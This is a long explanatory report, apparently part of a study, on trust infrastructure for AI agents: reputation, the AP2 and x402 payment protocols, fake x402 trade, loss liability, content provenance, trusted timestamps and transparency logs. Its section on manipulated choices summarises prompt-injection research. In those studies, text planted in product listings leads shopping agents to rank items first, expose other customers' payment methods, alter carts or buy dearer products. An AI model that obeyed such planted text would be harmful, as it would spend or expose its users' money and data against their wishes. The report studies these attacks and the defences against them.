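Legal identity is the strongest of the four against an attacker who wants thousands of accounts, and the only one that gives a cheated customer someone to sue. It makes most sense for sellers. The guesthouse already has a business address and a tax number, so it gives up little privacy by linking its agent to them. The traveller would give up much more if she had to attach her legal name to every review. An independent developer who sells a small tool from home is a harder case, with more privacy to lose than the guesthouse but less than the traveller.

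*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes to let people submit ratings without revealing their accounts, while preventing anyone from using the same credential twice. This could protect the traveller, but only if the issuer gives each person just one credential. The scheme would also hide the funding links that Xiong and colleagues relied on, so outsiders would find it much harder to notice if the issuer were careless.

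A payment company could instead confirm that a reviewer had bought something, without publishing her name. The guesthouse could still buy rooms from itself, but it would pay a processing fee on every fake booking. At 3%, a hundred fake $100 bookings would cost it $300, compared with 27 cents for a hundred ratings on Base. This would give payment companies considerable power over reputations and leave out agents whose services are free.

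## Payment protocols for agents

Once the traveller's assistant has chosen a guesthouse, it has to pay for the room, and someone may later have to prove that she agreed to the purchase. Card networks already reach most hotels, so paying for a $290 room is easier than proving that she agreed to it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. That assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase. For a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent, payment is the harder part, because the card fee would be many times the price and hardly anyone would dispute the charge.

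Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly for proving that a user authorized a purchase, while x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is mainly for transferring the money. They can work together, and AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that an agent pays for through x402.

### How AP2 records consent

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards.

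AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. In the guesthouse example, the shopping agent is the traveller's assistant and the merchant is the guesthouse. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds her card details, and a payment processor collects the money for the guesthouse. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen where she sees what she is approving. It must run ordinary software instead of a language model, because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. One company may fill several or all of these roles.

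AP2 records permission in signed mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the traveller is buying and goes to the guesthouse. A Payment Mandate covers how she is paying and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the assistant has yet to find, or closed, approving one exact purchase.

| | Open mandates | Closed mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One room in central Lisbon, up to $300 | Room 4, 14–17 May, $290 |
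| User present | Not needed | The user's key signs |
| User not present | The user's key signs | The agent's key signs |

When the traveller is present, the purchase works as follows:

1. The assistant puts together the booking, and the guesthouse signs a checkout that states the room, dates and price.
2. The assistant asks the credential provider which payment methods she has and picks one.
3. The trusted surface shows her the booking and the payment. She confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and her key signs both closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the guesthouse's checkout, so nobody can attach it to a different booking.
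4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the guesthouse, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token matches the checkout and takes the payment. The guesthouse and the processor each return a signed receipt.

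The specification concedes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the user is there to approve the final purchase. AP2 adds more when she isn't. She might want a room as soon as one becomes available, even if that happens at 3 a.m. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes this case:

1. The assistant proposes limits, and the trusted surface shows them to her. Her key signs the open mandates, which name the assistant's public key so that no other agent can use them. She can then leave.
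2. When the assistant finds a room, the guesthouse signs a checkout as before.
3. The assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key and links them to the open ones with a hash.
4. The credential provider and the guesthouse each receive the relevant open and closed mandates and check that the purchase is within her limits. The assistant reveals only the limits that each of them needs.
5. Payment proceeds as before. If the guesthouse can't tell whether the room meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the traveller back to approve the purchase herself.

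Some of this protection depends on the assistant following the rules. AP2 forbids an agent to present a second open mandate until it receives a rejection for the first, because otherwise it could buy two rooms. But a hijacked agent may ignore that rule, so the companies that check mandates also have to detect reuse. The specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, which the three-agent flight booking would need.

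Under one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent signs the mandates for the user with its own key, after she confirms on its screen. This is easier to deploy because she doesn't need a key. But if she and the company later disagree about what she approved, the mandate is little better evidence than the company's own account.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a portable record of what a cardholder allowed. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how the parties create and share the user's permission, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two overlap, since an AP2 mandate is already signed evidence. Verifiable Intent mainly adds a way for banks, card networks and shops to check the same record without relying on an operator's private logs, even for purchases that don't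 use AP2.

According to PPC Land, the record links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. Mastercard says each party sees only the details it needs, and more are available to check for fraud or resolve a dispute.

Verifiable Intent can enforce only some of a shopper's instructions. According to a copy of the specification's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, software checks conditions such as the amount and the payee at the time of purchase, but descriptive details such as brand, colour and size are only context. If the traveller asks for a quiet room under $300, software can enforce the price limit but not the request for quiet.

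### How x402 moves money

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Almost all x402 payments use a stablecoin called USDC. If the assistant wants a paid weather forecast for Lisbon, the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant requests the forecast from the weather service's server.
2. The server answers with 402, a code for "Payment Required" that web developers had long left unused. It adds the price, the token it accepts and the account to pay.
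3. The assistant signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that account. The authorisation includes an expiry time and a one-time number that prevents a second transfer.
4. The assistant repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the balance of the assistant's account.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The server sends the forecast, sometimes before the transfer is final.

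The assistant needs no account with the weather service, and the service needs no contract with a card company. That makes x402 well suited to tiny purchases from strangers. But the signature doesn't show that the traveller agreed to the payment, or what limits she set.

The signature also doesn't cover the item. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen et al., 2026) describes how a buyer can sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price. The paper's other attacks exploit the delay between checking a payment and completing it. For example, a buyer might send several requests at once with the same authorisation and receive several items for one payment. In tests on official software kits and a live service, up to 100% of resources leaked. A seller can prevent much of this by checking which item each payment is for and waiting for the transfer before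 delivering, although waiting slows each purchase.

### Three other protocols

Visa and the payments company Stripe have also backed protocols for agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol has the same initials as IBM's Agent Communication Protocol but is a different project.

| Protocol | Main backers | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo Labs | Answers a request with a price, as x402 does, but can also take cards | Released in March 2026; much less traffic than x402 in spring 2026 |
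| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets an assistant place an order with a shop and pass on a limited payment token | Released in September 2025, first for purchases inside ChatGPT |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa | Adds a signature to an agent's web requests, so that a shop can recognise agents Visa has approved | Released in October 2025; Visa is working to make it compatible with rivals |

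These protocols do different jobs, so a shop could reasonably use several. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winner, since there probably won't be one. The companies seem to agree. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces.

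### How much x402 trade is real

x402 payments appear on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them, unlike most card payments by agents. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* cites about 130 million transactions by May 2026 as evidence that x402 has become infrastructure, but a July study by four of the paper's seven authors undermines that conclusion.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the blockchain with the most x402 traffic, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

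The researchers first had to find out who had paid. The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction because the facilitator submits it, so they looked up the account that had signed the authorisation and checked that the money had left that account.

One person or company can control thousands of accounts, so the researchers traced where each account's money had come from and grouped accounts that shared an unusual funder or had improbably similar addresses. They didn't group accounts just because their money came from the same exchange, a precaution that the study of ERC-8004 ratings apparently lacked. They then checked whether each payment had gone to an account outside the payer's group.

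| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and seller belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

The blockchain alone can't show that any of these payments were genuine trade, because it doesn't record whether a seller delivered anything. The evidence is strongest for $187,861, about 0.4% of the total value, which services in Coinbase's public catalogue received from payers with no known link to them. At most $20.3 million, or 45.9%, could be genuine, because the researchers showed the rest to be fictitious.

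Both ends of that wide range are uncertain. Some sellers in the catalogue may have secretly paid themselves, and the $187,861 leaves out honest sellers outside it. The internal payments could also include real business, because a company that holds money for many customers' agents would fund all their accounts from one place, as a fraudster would. I would still put more weight on the lower figure than on the headline count, because only 234 sellers in the catalogue took in $10 or more through x402.

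Automation makes it harder to detect fake trade. Thousands of identical trades at regular intervals look suspicious on a stock exchange, but an honest agent that buys a price update every minute produces the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on where the money ended up.

The money often returned to where it started. In one group, a funder gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each. They made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which returned 98% of what it received to the funder. This cost the group $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment. In another case, three accounts paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another.

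Payments like these are cheap because the facilitator covers the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000. The operators could benefit from a high count, because public rankings order services by completed transactions and some cryptocurrency projects promote themselves with such figures.

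The pattern over time also doesn't look much like growing demand. Payments jumped to 64 million in November 2025, but the number of paying accounts fell from 175,234 in October to 118,764. The largest lasting drop in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator introduced a fee. Some of the largest groups were also winding down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

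x402 clearly works as a way to make tiny payments, and its volume shows that the system can handle them in large numbers. It says very little about whether agents are buying from strangers. Together with the tiny share of Black Friday orders that agents placed, it suggests that demand for agent payments is still small, even though companies have built plenty of ways to make them.

### Valid signatures on manipulated choices

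AP2 has a different weakness. Its signatures protect a purchase only from changes made after the mandates are signed, but the assistant chooses what to buy before then, partly based on text that sellers wrote.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested this in January on version 0.1 (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026). They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, such as an order to rank it first, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without the instruction. In another ten trials, a malicious user told the agent to retrieve someone else's account data, and it exposed the data twice.

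The study shows that the attack can work, but it covered only one shopping task, with ten trials for each condition, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would work. Even if the attack gets the shoes ranked first, the user could still reject them.

In *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues looked for weaknesses across all of AP2 version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own and carried out five attacks that together covered the eight high-risk threats.

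A seller could corrupt the limits themselves. In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A software update has weakened the part of her assistant that compares proposed limits with her request. The seller claims on its page that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the assistant proposes an open mandate for $80 that doesn't restrict who can receive the money. She sees the higher limit but trusts the explanation and approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80, and the charge passes every signature and limit check.

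A more technical attack exploits a field in which the shopping agent reports how risky a payment is. Google's sample code passes this field along without checking where the information came from. A thief's agent could therefore report that a stolen card is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The researchers propose accepting such reports only if an authorised party has signed them.

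Aviv and colleagues show that these attacks are possible but don't estimate how common they would be, and real deployments may add safeguards that the test system lacked. Their severity ratings are fairly consistent. Eight outside experts who scored a sample of the threats reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, provided the missing success rates in September. They ran Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2 and planted text in product listings to attempt three kinds of manipulation:

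| Attack | What the planted text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Tells the assistant to fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 attempts |
| Altered cart | Tells it to add an item, change a price or pay someone else | 56% of 50 attempts |
| Misleading fact | Claims, for example, that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | 73.3% of 90 attempts |

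The lookup exposed descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. Google accepted this as a moderate-severity bug. The first two rates come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, after the researchers had improved their wording over three rounds. With the first wording, the rates were 32% and 14%. The third rate is how often that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recommended the more expensive product when used as the assistant.

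The misleading fact is the most troubling of the three because it contains no instruction that a model could learn to ignore. It succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of attempts on the 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, and the larger models weren't reliably safer. It succeeded in 41.1% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the seller or suggest another product. Better training therefore seems able to help, but a shop or a bank can't choose which model a customer's assistant runs on.

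Google's consumer assistant resisted the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials, which it never did without the claim. A filter on what users type is therefore not enough for an assistant that also reads sellers' pages.

AP2's designers could fairly reply that they never promised good choices, and that nobody blames the card network when people fall for false claims about stock levels. The protocol's security documentation calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the limits in mandates to contain the damage. This is a reasonable but partial defence, and Google's sample agent for users who are present left those limits empty.

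All three studies conclude, by different routes, that a mandate can be valid even if someone manipulated the agent's choice beforehand. The same problem would affect any payment protocol that checks an agent's order without checking what persuaded the agent to place it.

### Checking the cart against the request

AP2's limits stop some of these attacks when someone sets them. Louck and colleagues tested these limits on successful manipulations from 27 models. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money, and a limit set at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither limit caught any of the 597 unrequested extras, because the total hadn't changed.

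The researchers also propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds three checks:

- **Credential lookup.** The assistant never names the customer whose payment methods it wants. The system uses the account that is logged in and issues a single-use token for that account.
- **Cart.** Software saves the products and prices that the seller displayed. It rejects a cart with a different price, an item that wasn't displayed, too large a quantity or the wrong payee.
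- **Extra spending.** If the user hasn't set a budget and the assistant picks a dearer product when a cheaper one also meets her request, the system asks her to confirm.

In the tests, the first two checks blocked the credential and cart attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They compare identities and numbers, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text. An extra filter that looked for suspicious wording flagged 12% of harmless cases in one test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their cart instructions past it.

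Misleading facts are harder to stop because the cart matches what the seller displayed. The cart check rejected none of 68 such purchases. The spending check flagged all 68, but it also interrupted legitimate purchases. In 24 cases, the more expensive product was the right choice. The spending check asked for confirmation in all 16 of those cases without a budget and in none of the eight with one.

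Setting a budget avoids the interruption because anything within it counts as approved. With a $300 limit, a false claim could still move the traveller from a $200 room to a $290 one without a warning. The check also misses manipulated choices that cost no more than the alternative, and it depends on her reading the request before she taps "yes". A-VIP is a convincing remedy for forged carts but only a partial one for bad advice. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be useful.

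### Who bears the loss

Suppose the assistant books a $290 room because the guesthouse falsely claimed its $200 rooms were closed. If the traveller paid by card, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. The seller can contest it with evidence. Card rules vary by country and network, but sellers usually bear the loss from online fraud. If the bank confirmed the buyer's identity, the bank generally bears the loss instead. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50.

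These rules work better for stolen cards than for manipulated assistants. The traveller did authorise her assistant to spend up to $300, and the guesthouse could use the mandate as proof against her. Her better argument is that the guesthouse misled her assistant, but the mandate and receipts don't have to include the false claim. A-VIP's saved copy of the listing wouldn't help much either, because it records products and prices but not the description.

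AP2 leaves this question to the payment networks. According to its documentation, the protocol is meant to give them evidence for deciding who is liable, but the specification doesn't cover how they should resolve disputes or how long anyone should keep the evidence. Her bank might receive the Payment Mandate, but the details of the room are in the Checkout Mandate, which the guesthouse or the assistant would have to provide. AP2 has no automatic way to request it yet.

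EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today. That would help a bank notice when an agent had exceeded its limit, but it wouldn't settle who pays when someone tricked an agent that stayed within its limit.

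Stablecoin payments leave less to dispute because nobody in the system can simply reverse them. Once the blockchain confirms a transfer, the facilitator doesn't return the money. The traveller gets a refund only if the guesthouse sends her a new payment, or if she wins a claim against the guesthouse or her assistant's operator. Combining x402 with an AP2 mandate would give her better evidence for such a claim but wouldn't make the payment reversible.

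The table gives the likely first result in each case, before anyone goes to court.

| What went wrong | Card | Stablecoin through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her card or key | Usually the seller or her bank loses | She loses |
| The guesthouse never provided the room | The guesthouse usually loses after a chargeback | She loses unless it refunds her |
| The assistant exceeded her limit | Unsettled; the mandate supports her | She loses unless the seller or operator refunds her |
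| Someone manipulated the assistant within her limit | Unsettled; the mandate may count against her | She loses unless the seller or operator refunds her |
| The seller delivered before the payment failed | Depends on whether the bank had approved the payment | The seller loses |

The lack of refunds in x402 hardly matters when an agent buys a weather forecast for a tenth of a cent, and a dispute process would cost far more than the forecast. But having no refunds is a serious drawback when the agent books a hotel room. The parties could use escrow, or an operator could promise to cover mistakes, but both options add costs that x402 was meant to avoid.

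The rules on losses also affect who will ask for proof of consent. A guesthouse that takes cards can lose a chargeback, so it has a reason to ask for a mandate and keep it. A guesthouse that takes stablecoins receives payments that cannot be reversed, so it gains much less from proving that the traveller agreed. Card payments are therefore more likely than x402 to make mandates a normal part of buying through an agent.

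## Provenance and timestamps

The traveller's best argument against the guesthouse is that its page contained a false claim that the $200 rooms were closed. To win on that argument, she has to show that the claim came from the guesthouse and was on the page when her assistant booked. **Provenance** means where a file, message or record came from and how people or programs changed it afterwards. A **trusted timestamp** is proof from someone other than the record's owner that certain data existed by a certain time.

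Ordinary records are weak evidence of either. Whoever controls a computer can change the dates on its files. Forging a month of business records used to be slow, because the emails, invoices and logs all had to agree with one another. A language model can write them in minutes and check them for contradictions. This also hurts honest people, since the guesthouse can dismiss a genuine copy of its page as something her assistant made up.

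A sub-agent that ran for ten seconds also can't be questioned later, whereas a human travel agent who booked the room could testify about what she saw. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent's records may long outlast the agent. They add that an agent's own records can't by themselves provide non-repudiation, the assurance that a party can't credibly deny what it did.

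### Signed histories for pictures and documents

The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". Its standard puts those facts in a signed record called a Content Credential. For a photo of a hotel room, this could work as follows:

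1. The camera creates a credential with the entry "created" and a hash of the picture, and signs it.
2. The hotel opens the picture in an editing program and uses an AI tool to replace the view from the window. The program adds the entries "opened" and "edited", marks the edit as AI-assisted, and signs a new credential with a hash of the changed picture.
3. The traveller's assistant checks the signatures and compares the hash with the picture it received. It can then see that AI changed the picture after the camera took it.

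C2PA can attach a separate AI marker to each action, so it can distinguish a human-made original from a later AI edit. But the history covers only what happened to the file. If a hotel photographs a better room in the building next door and presents it as its own, a camera that hasn't been tampered with will still produce a valid credential.

Credentials are also easy to lose. They are usually stored as metadata, which is extra information saved with the picture, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. SoftwareSeni, a software company, warns in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* that platforms break the chain of provenance when they strip metadata from uploads.

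A missing credential therefore doesn't show whether a photo is genuine. The photo may come from an old camera or have passed through a website that removed the metadata, or someone may have deleted its history to hide something embarrassing. The standard is also opt-in. An assistant that rejected every unsigned picture would mostly penalize hotels with older equipment.

C2PA reports more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. SoftwareSeni reports that some phones, professional cameras and large platforms now support C2PA's credentials, and that a public list has shown which products pass its tests since testing began in 2025. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes people starting to rely on credentials, but the initiative promotes them. Counts of members and products don't show how many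 pictures still have a credential when someone looks at them, or how many agents check credentials.

Legal duties may spread marking faster than demand from agents does. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. The mark would identify content as made by AI without showing whether it is true. It would do little to help the traveller, because the claim about closed rooms would be false even if a person had written it.

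### How a trusted timestamp works

In the disputed flight booking, the agency and the traveller's assistant have conflicting records of when she cancelled. The usual protocol for settling when a record existed is RFC 3161, an IETF standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. Her assistant could use it when it sends the cancellation:

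1. The assistant's software computes the hash of the cancellation message.
2. It sends the hash and a fresh random number to a time-stamping authority. The authority never receives the message itself.
3. The authority puts the hash, the random number, the time and a serial number into a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The software checks the signature, and checks that the hash and random number are the ones it sent. The random number shows that nobody has substituted an old reply.
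5. Months later, anyone with the message and the token can hash the message again, compare the two hashes and check the authority's signature.

If the token gives the time as 14:02, the message existed by then. The token doesn't identify who asked for it, and it doesn't show that the agency received the message. To prove receipt, the traveller needs a signed acknowledgement from the agency's agent. If she timestamps the acknowledgement too, she can prove that the agency knew of the cancellation by the time on the second token.

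A timestamp gives the latest time a record could have been created, but the record may be much older. To show that a record is recent, its maker has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number the airline sent that morning.

Timestamps also help when someone steals a signing key. Suppose an operator discovers a theft and revokes its key at 15:00. The thief can still sign a mandate and write 14:00 on it, but can't get an honest authority to timestamp it 14:00. A timestamp from before 15:00 doesn't rule out the thief, who may have stolen the key hours earlier. Adams and colleagues note that the rules for a signature may allow its owner some time to report a stolen key, so the signature isn't fully dependable until that period ends.

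Anyone who steals a timestamping authority's signing key can issue backdated tokens, so after a theft, no token signed with that key is reliable by itself. The authority's list of the tokens it issued may help separate real ones from forgeries, and so may a second token from a different authority. Using two authorities is a cheap precaution for valuable contracts.

Unlike an agent ID, a timestamp is useful even if no counterparty has agreed in advance to recognise it. Operators can already timestamp their records using a 25-year-old standard, so those that don't probably lack a motive.

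The protocol doesn't stop the agency from timestamping two records on the same afternoon, one showing the cancellation before the purchase and one showing it after. The authority sees only hashes, so it can't notice the contradiction, and the agency can later produce whichever record suits it.

### A log of eight records

A transparency log, like the one that holds the Agent Name Service's registrations, makes that trick harder because the agency would have to put both records where others can find them. Most such logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines one for logging website certificates.

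With eight records, the operator first hashes each record. It then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
                    root
               /            \
          h1-4                h5-8
         /    \              /    \
     h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. Suppose the traveller's cancellation is record 3. To prove that it is in the log, the operator sends her three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8.

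1. Her software hashes the cancellation to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. It hashes h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. It hashes h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the signed root.

If they match, her record is in the log, and she has checked this without seeing the other seven. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion records, 30 hashes are enough, which take up 960 bytes with SHA-256.

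If the operator later changes record 3, then h3, h3-4, h1-4 and the root all change. An outside monitor can catch this without downloading everything again. Suppose the monitor saved the root, h1-4, when the log held four records. The operator now sends h5-8, and the monitor hashes h1-4 and h5-8 together. If the result is the new root, the first four records are the same as before. The same check on a billion records takes at most 31 hashes, by Laurie and colleagues' formula.

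A log doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad record, so it is useful only if somebody checks it. Website owners have a reason to watch certificate logs, because an unexpected certificate may mean that someone is impersonating them. Browsers have also pushed certificate authorities to use these logs. It is less obvious who would watch a log of hotel bookings before a dispute starts.

### Signed statements and receipts

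Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), an IETF project, extends the idea from certificates to other signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, limit their examples to software supply chains, where a buyer might want proof that someone tested a program. The same steps would work for an agent's booking:

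1. The operator writes a statement, such as "our agent booked room 4 for $290". It adds its own name and a subject, such as the booking number, and signs everything. If the details are private, the statement can contain a hash instead.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its published rules about which statements it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion.
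4. The operator attaches the receipt to the statement. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check it, even offline.

Steele, Birkholz and colleagues describe how a verifier checks a receipt in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*. The verifier computes the root from the hashes in the receipt, then checks the service's signature on that root.

The subject makes it possible to find everything the agency registered about one booking, including two versions of a cancellation, but only if the agency registers both versions under the same booking number. Birkholz and colleagues accept that companies can withhold statements, and tell anyone relying on a statement to reject it if no trusted service has issued a receipt for it.

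Receipts can also reveal more than a company intends, because they may include the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of security breaches, where each receipt shows how many breaches came before. Similarly, if a guesthouse kept a log only of its bookings, each guest's receipt would show how many bookings it had taken.

The SCITT architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. Both the architecture and the receipt format are Proposed Standards, the first formal level of an IETF standard. In late November, the IETF's editors had the specification for connecting software to a transparency service, and the steering group was due to consider a further receipt format on 17 December.

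The parts specific to agents are much less settled. The same page lists 39 related drafts that the working group hasn't adopted. Fifteen have "agent" in the title, and one of those is a notice that the work has stopped. Companies can already exchange receipts in a standard form, but they have no agreed standard for what a statement about an agent's action should contain.

### A false statement with a perfect timestamp

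Suppose the guesthouse signs the false statement "all $200 rooms are closed from 14 to 17 May", timestamps it at 10:04 and registers it with a transparency service. Every check still passes. Birkholz and colleagues state explicitly that registration proves only who produced a statement.

The traveller is still better off than before. The guesthouse can't deny making the claim or quietly change its date, and if its own records show that it sold a $200 room at 10:30, she has a strong case. The guesthouse can register a correction, but the original stays in the log.

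She has a much weaker case if only her assistant timestamps the page. The token would prove that the assistant had a file containing the claim at 10:04, but the assistant could have written that file. HTTPS doesn't solve this, because it protects the page in transit but doesn't leave a signature she could show to a court. She needs the guesthouse to sign its claims, but a guesthouse that plans to mislead agents has good reason not to. Assistants could refuse to rely on unsigned claims about price and availability, but if only one did, it would find very few rooms.

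### Two bids and two clocks

Suppose a guesthouse auctions its last room, and a tie goes to the earlier bid. Two assistants each bid $290. The first sends its bid 100 milliseconds before noon, but its clock is 80 milliseconds fast, so it records the time as 20 milliseconds before noon. The second sends its bid 50 milliseconds before noon and has an accurate clock. In their records, the second bid appears to be 30 milliseconds earlier, although both assistants are honest.

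Timestamps from outside authorities help only if the authorities' clocks are good enough. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the times on two tokens, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the largest errors that their clocks may have. Under RFC 3161, the order is certain only if

|*t*₁ − *t*₂| > *a*₁ + *a*₂

Tokens 50 milliseconds apart can show which of two auction bids was stamped first if each clock is accurate to within one millisecond, but not if each may be wrong by 100 milliseconds. A single authority can also promise that the times on its tokens always follow the order in which it issued them. But a token gives the time when the authority stamped the bid, so a slow connection can still put the earlier bidder second. Transparency logs have the same problem, since companies may not register statements in the order they signed them.

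Financial regulators faced this problem long before AI agents. A stock exchange may receive thousands of orders a second, and regulators who suspect manipulation need to reconstruct what happened across several exchanges. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) required trading firms to keep their clocks within set limits of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time. These limits applied from January 2018 until 1 March 2026. The last column applies the formula above to two firms whose clocks are both at the limit.

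| Type of trading | Largest permitted clock error | Gap needed to prove which firm acted first |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading by algorithm | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond | More than 2 milliseconds |
| Trading by voice, negotiated deals and quotes that need a person's response | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |

The exchanges' own clocks had to be accurate to 100 microseconds or one millisecond, depending on the speed of their systems. High-frequency firms also had to record times to the microsecond, so their timestamps could be far more precise than their clocks were accurate. A newer regulation, 2025/1155, has replaced these rules and also covers clock synchronisation, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025).

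The old rules are a useful precedent because they matched accuracy to the speed of the activity. The Commission saw little point in millisecond clocks for deals that people negotiated by phone. Such clocks would also be of little use to most agents that book hotels, because a language model often takes seconds to decide and an error of one second would rarely matter. The rules also required each firm to identify the exact point in its system where it applied the timestamp. For an agent, that could be when the model chose the room, when the software sent the order or when the hotel received it. The gaps between those moments may be much larger than any clock error.

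In the guesthouse's auction, the auctioneer can rank bids by when they arrive on its own clock and send each bidder a signed receipt. This is simpler than synchronising every bidder's clock and avoids disputes over whose clock is right, but it favours bidders with faster connections and requires all bidders to trust the auctioneer. Common time rules become necessary when someone has to put events at several independent companies in order. Financial regulators had the authority to impose such rules, but agents that deal across hotels, airlines and shops have no equivalent supervisor.

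### One log, two versions

A dishonest log operator can keep two versions of the eight-record log. It might show the traveller a version in which record 3 is her cancellation at 14:02, and show the airline one in which record 3 is a cancellation at 16:10. Each version has its own signed root, and the operator can supply a valid three-hash proof for either. It can also extend both versions for years without failing a consistency check, as long as it keeps showing each party the same version.

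Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. SCITT requires a log to have the same history for everyone but leaves it to the log's builders to ensure this. A receipt is therefore good evidence that a record is in some version of the log, but the traveller can't tell from her receipt alone whether the airline has the same version.

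She can find out by comparing roots with the airline. If they hold different signed roots for a log of eight records, the two signatures prove that the operator showed them different histories. They don't need to show each other any bookings. An independent witness could also collect the roots and countersign only one for each log size. Or the operator could publish the roots on a separate ledger, which is the Agent Name Service's main defence. Registering a statement with two unrelated services would also help, because both would have to cheat.

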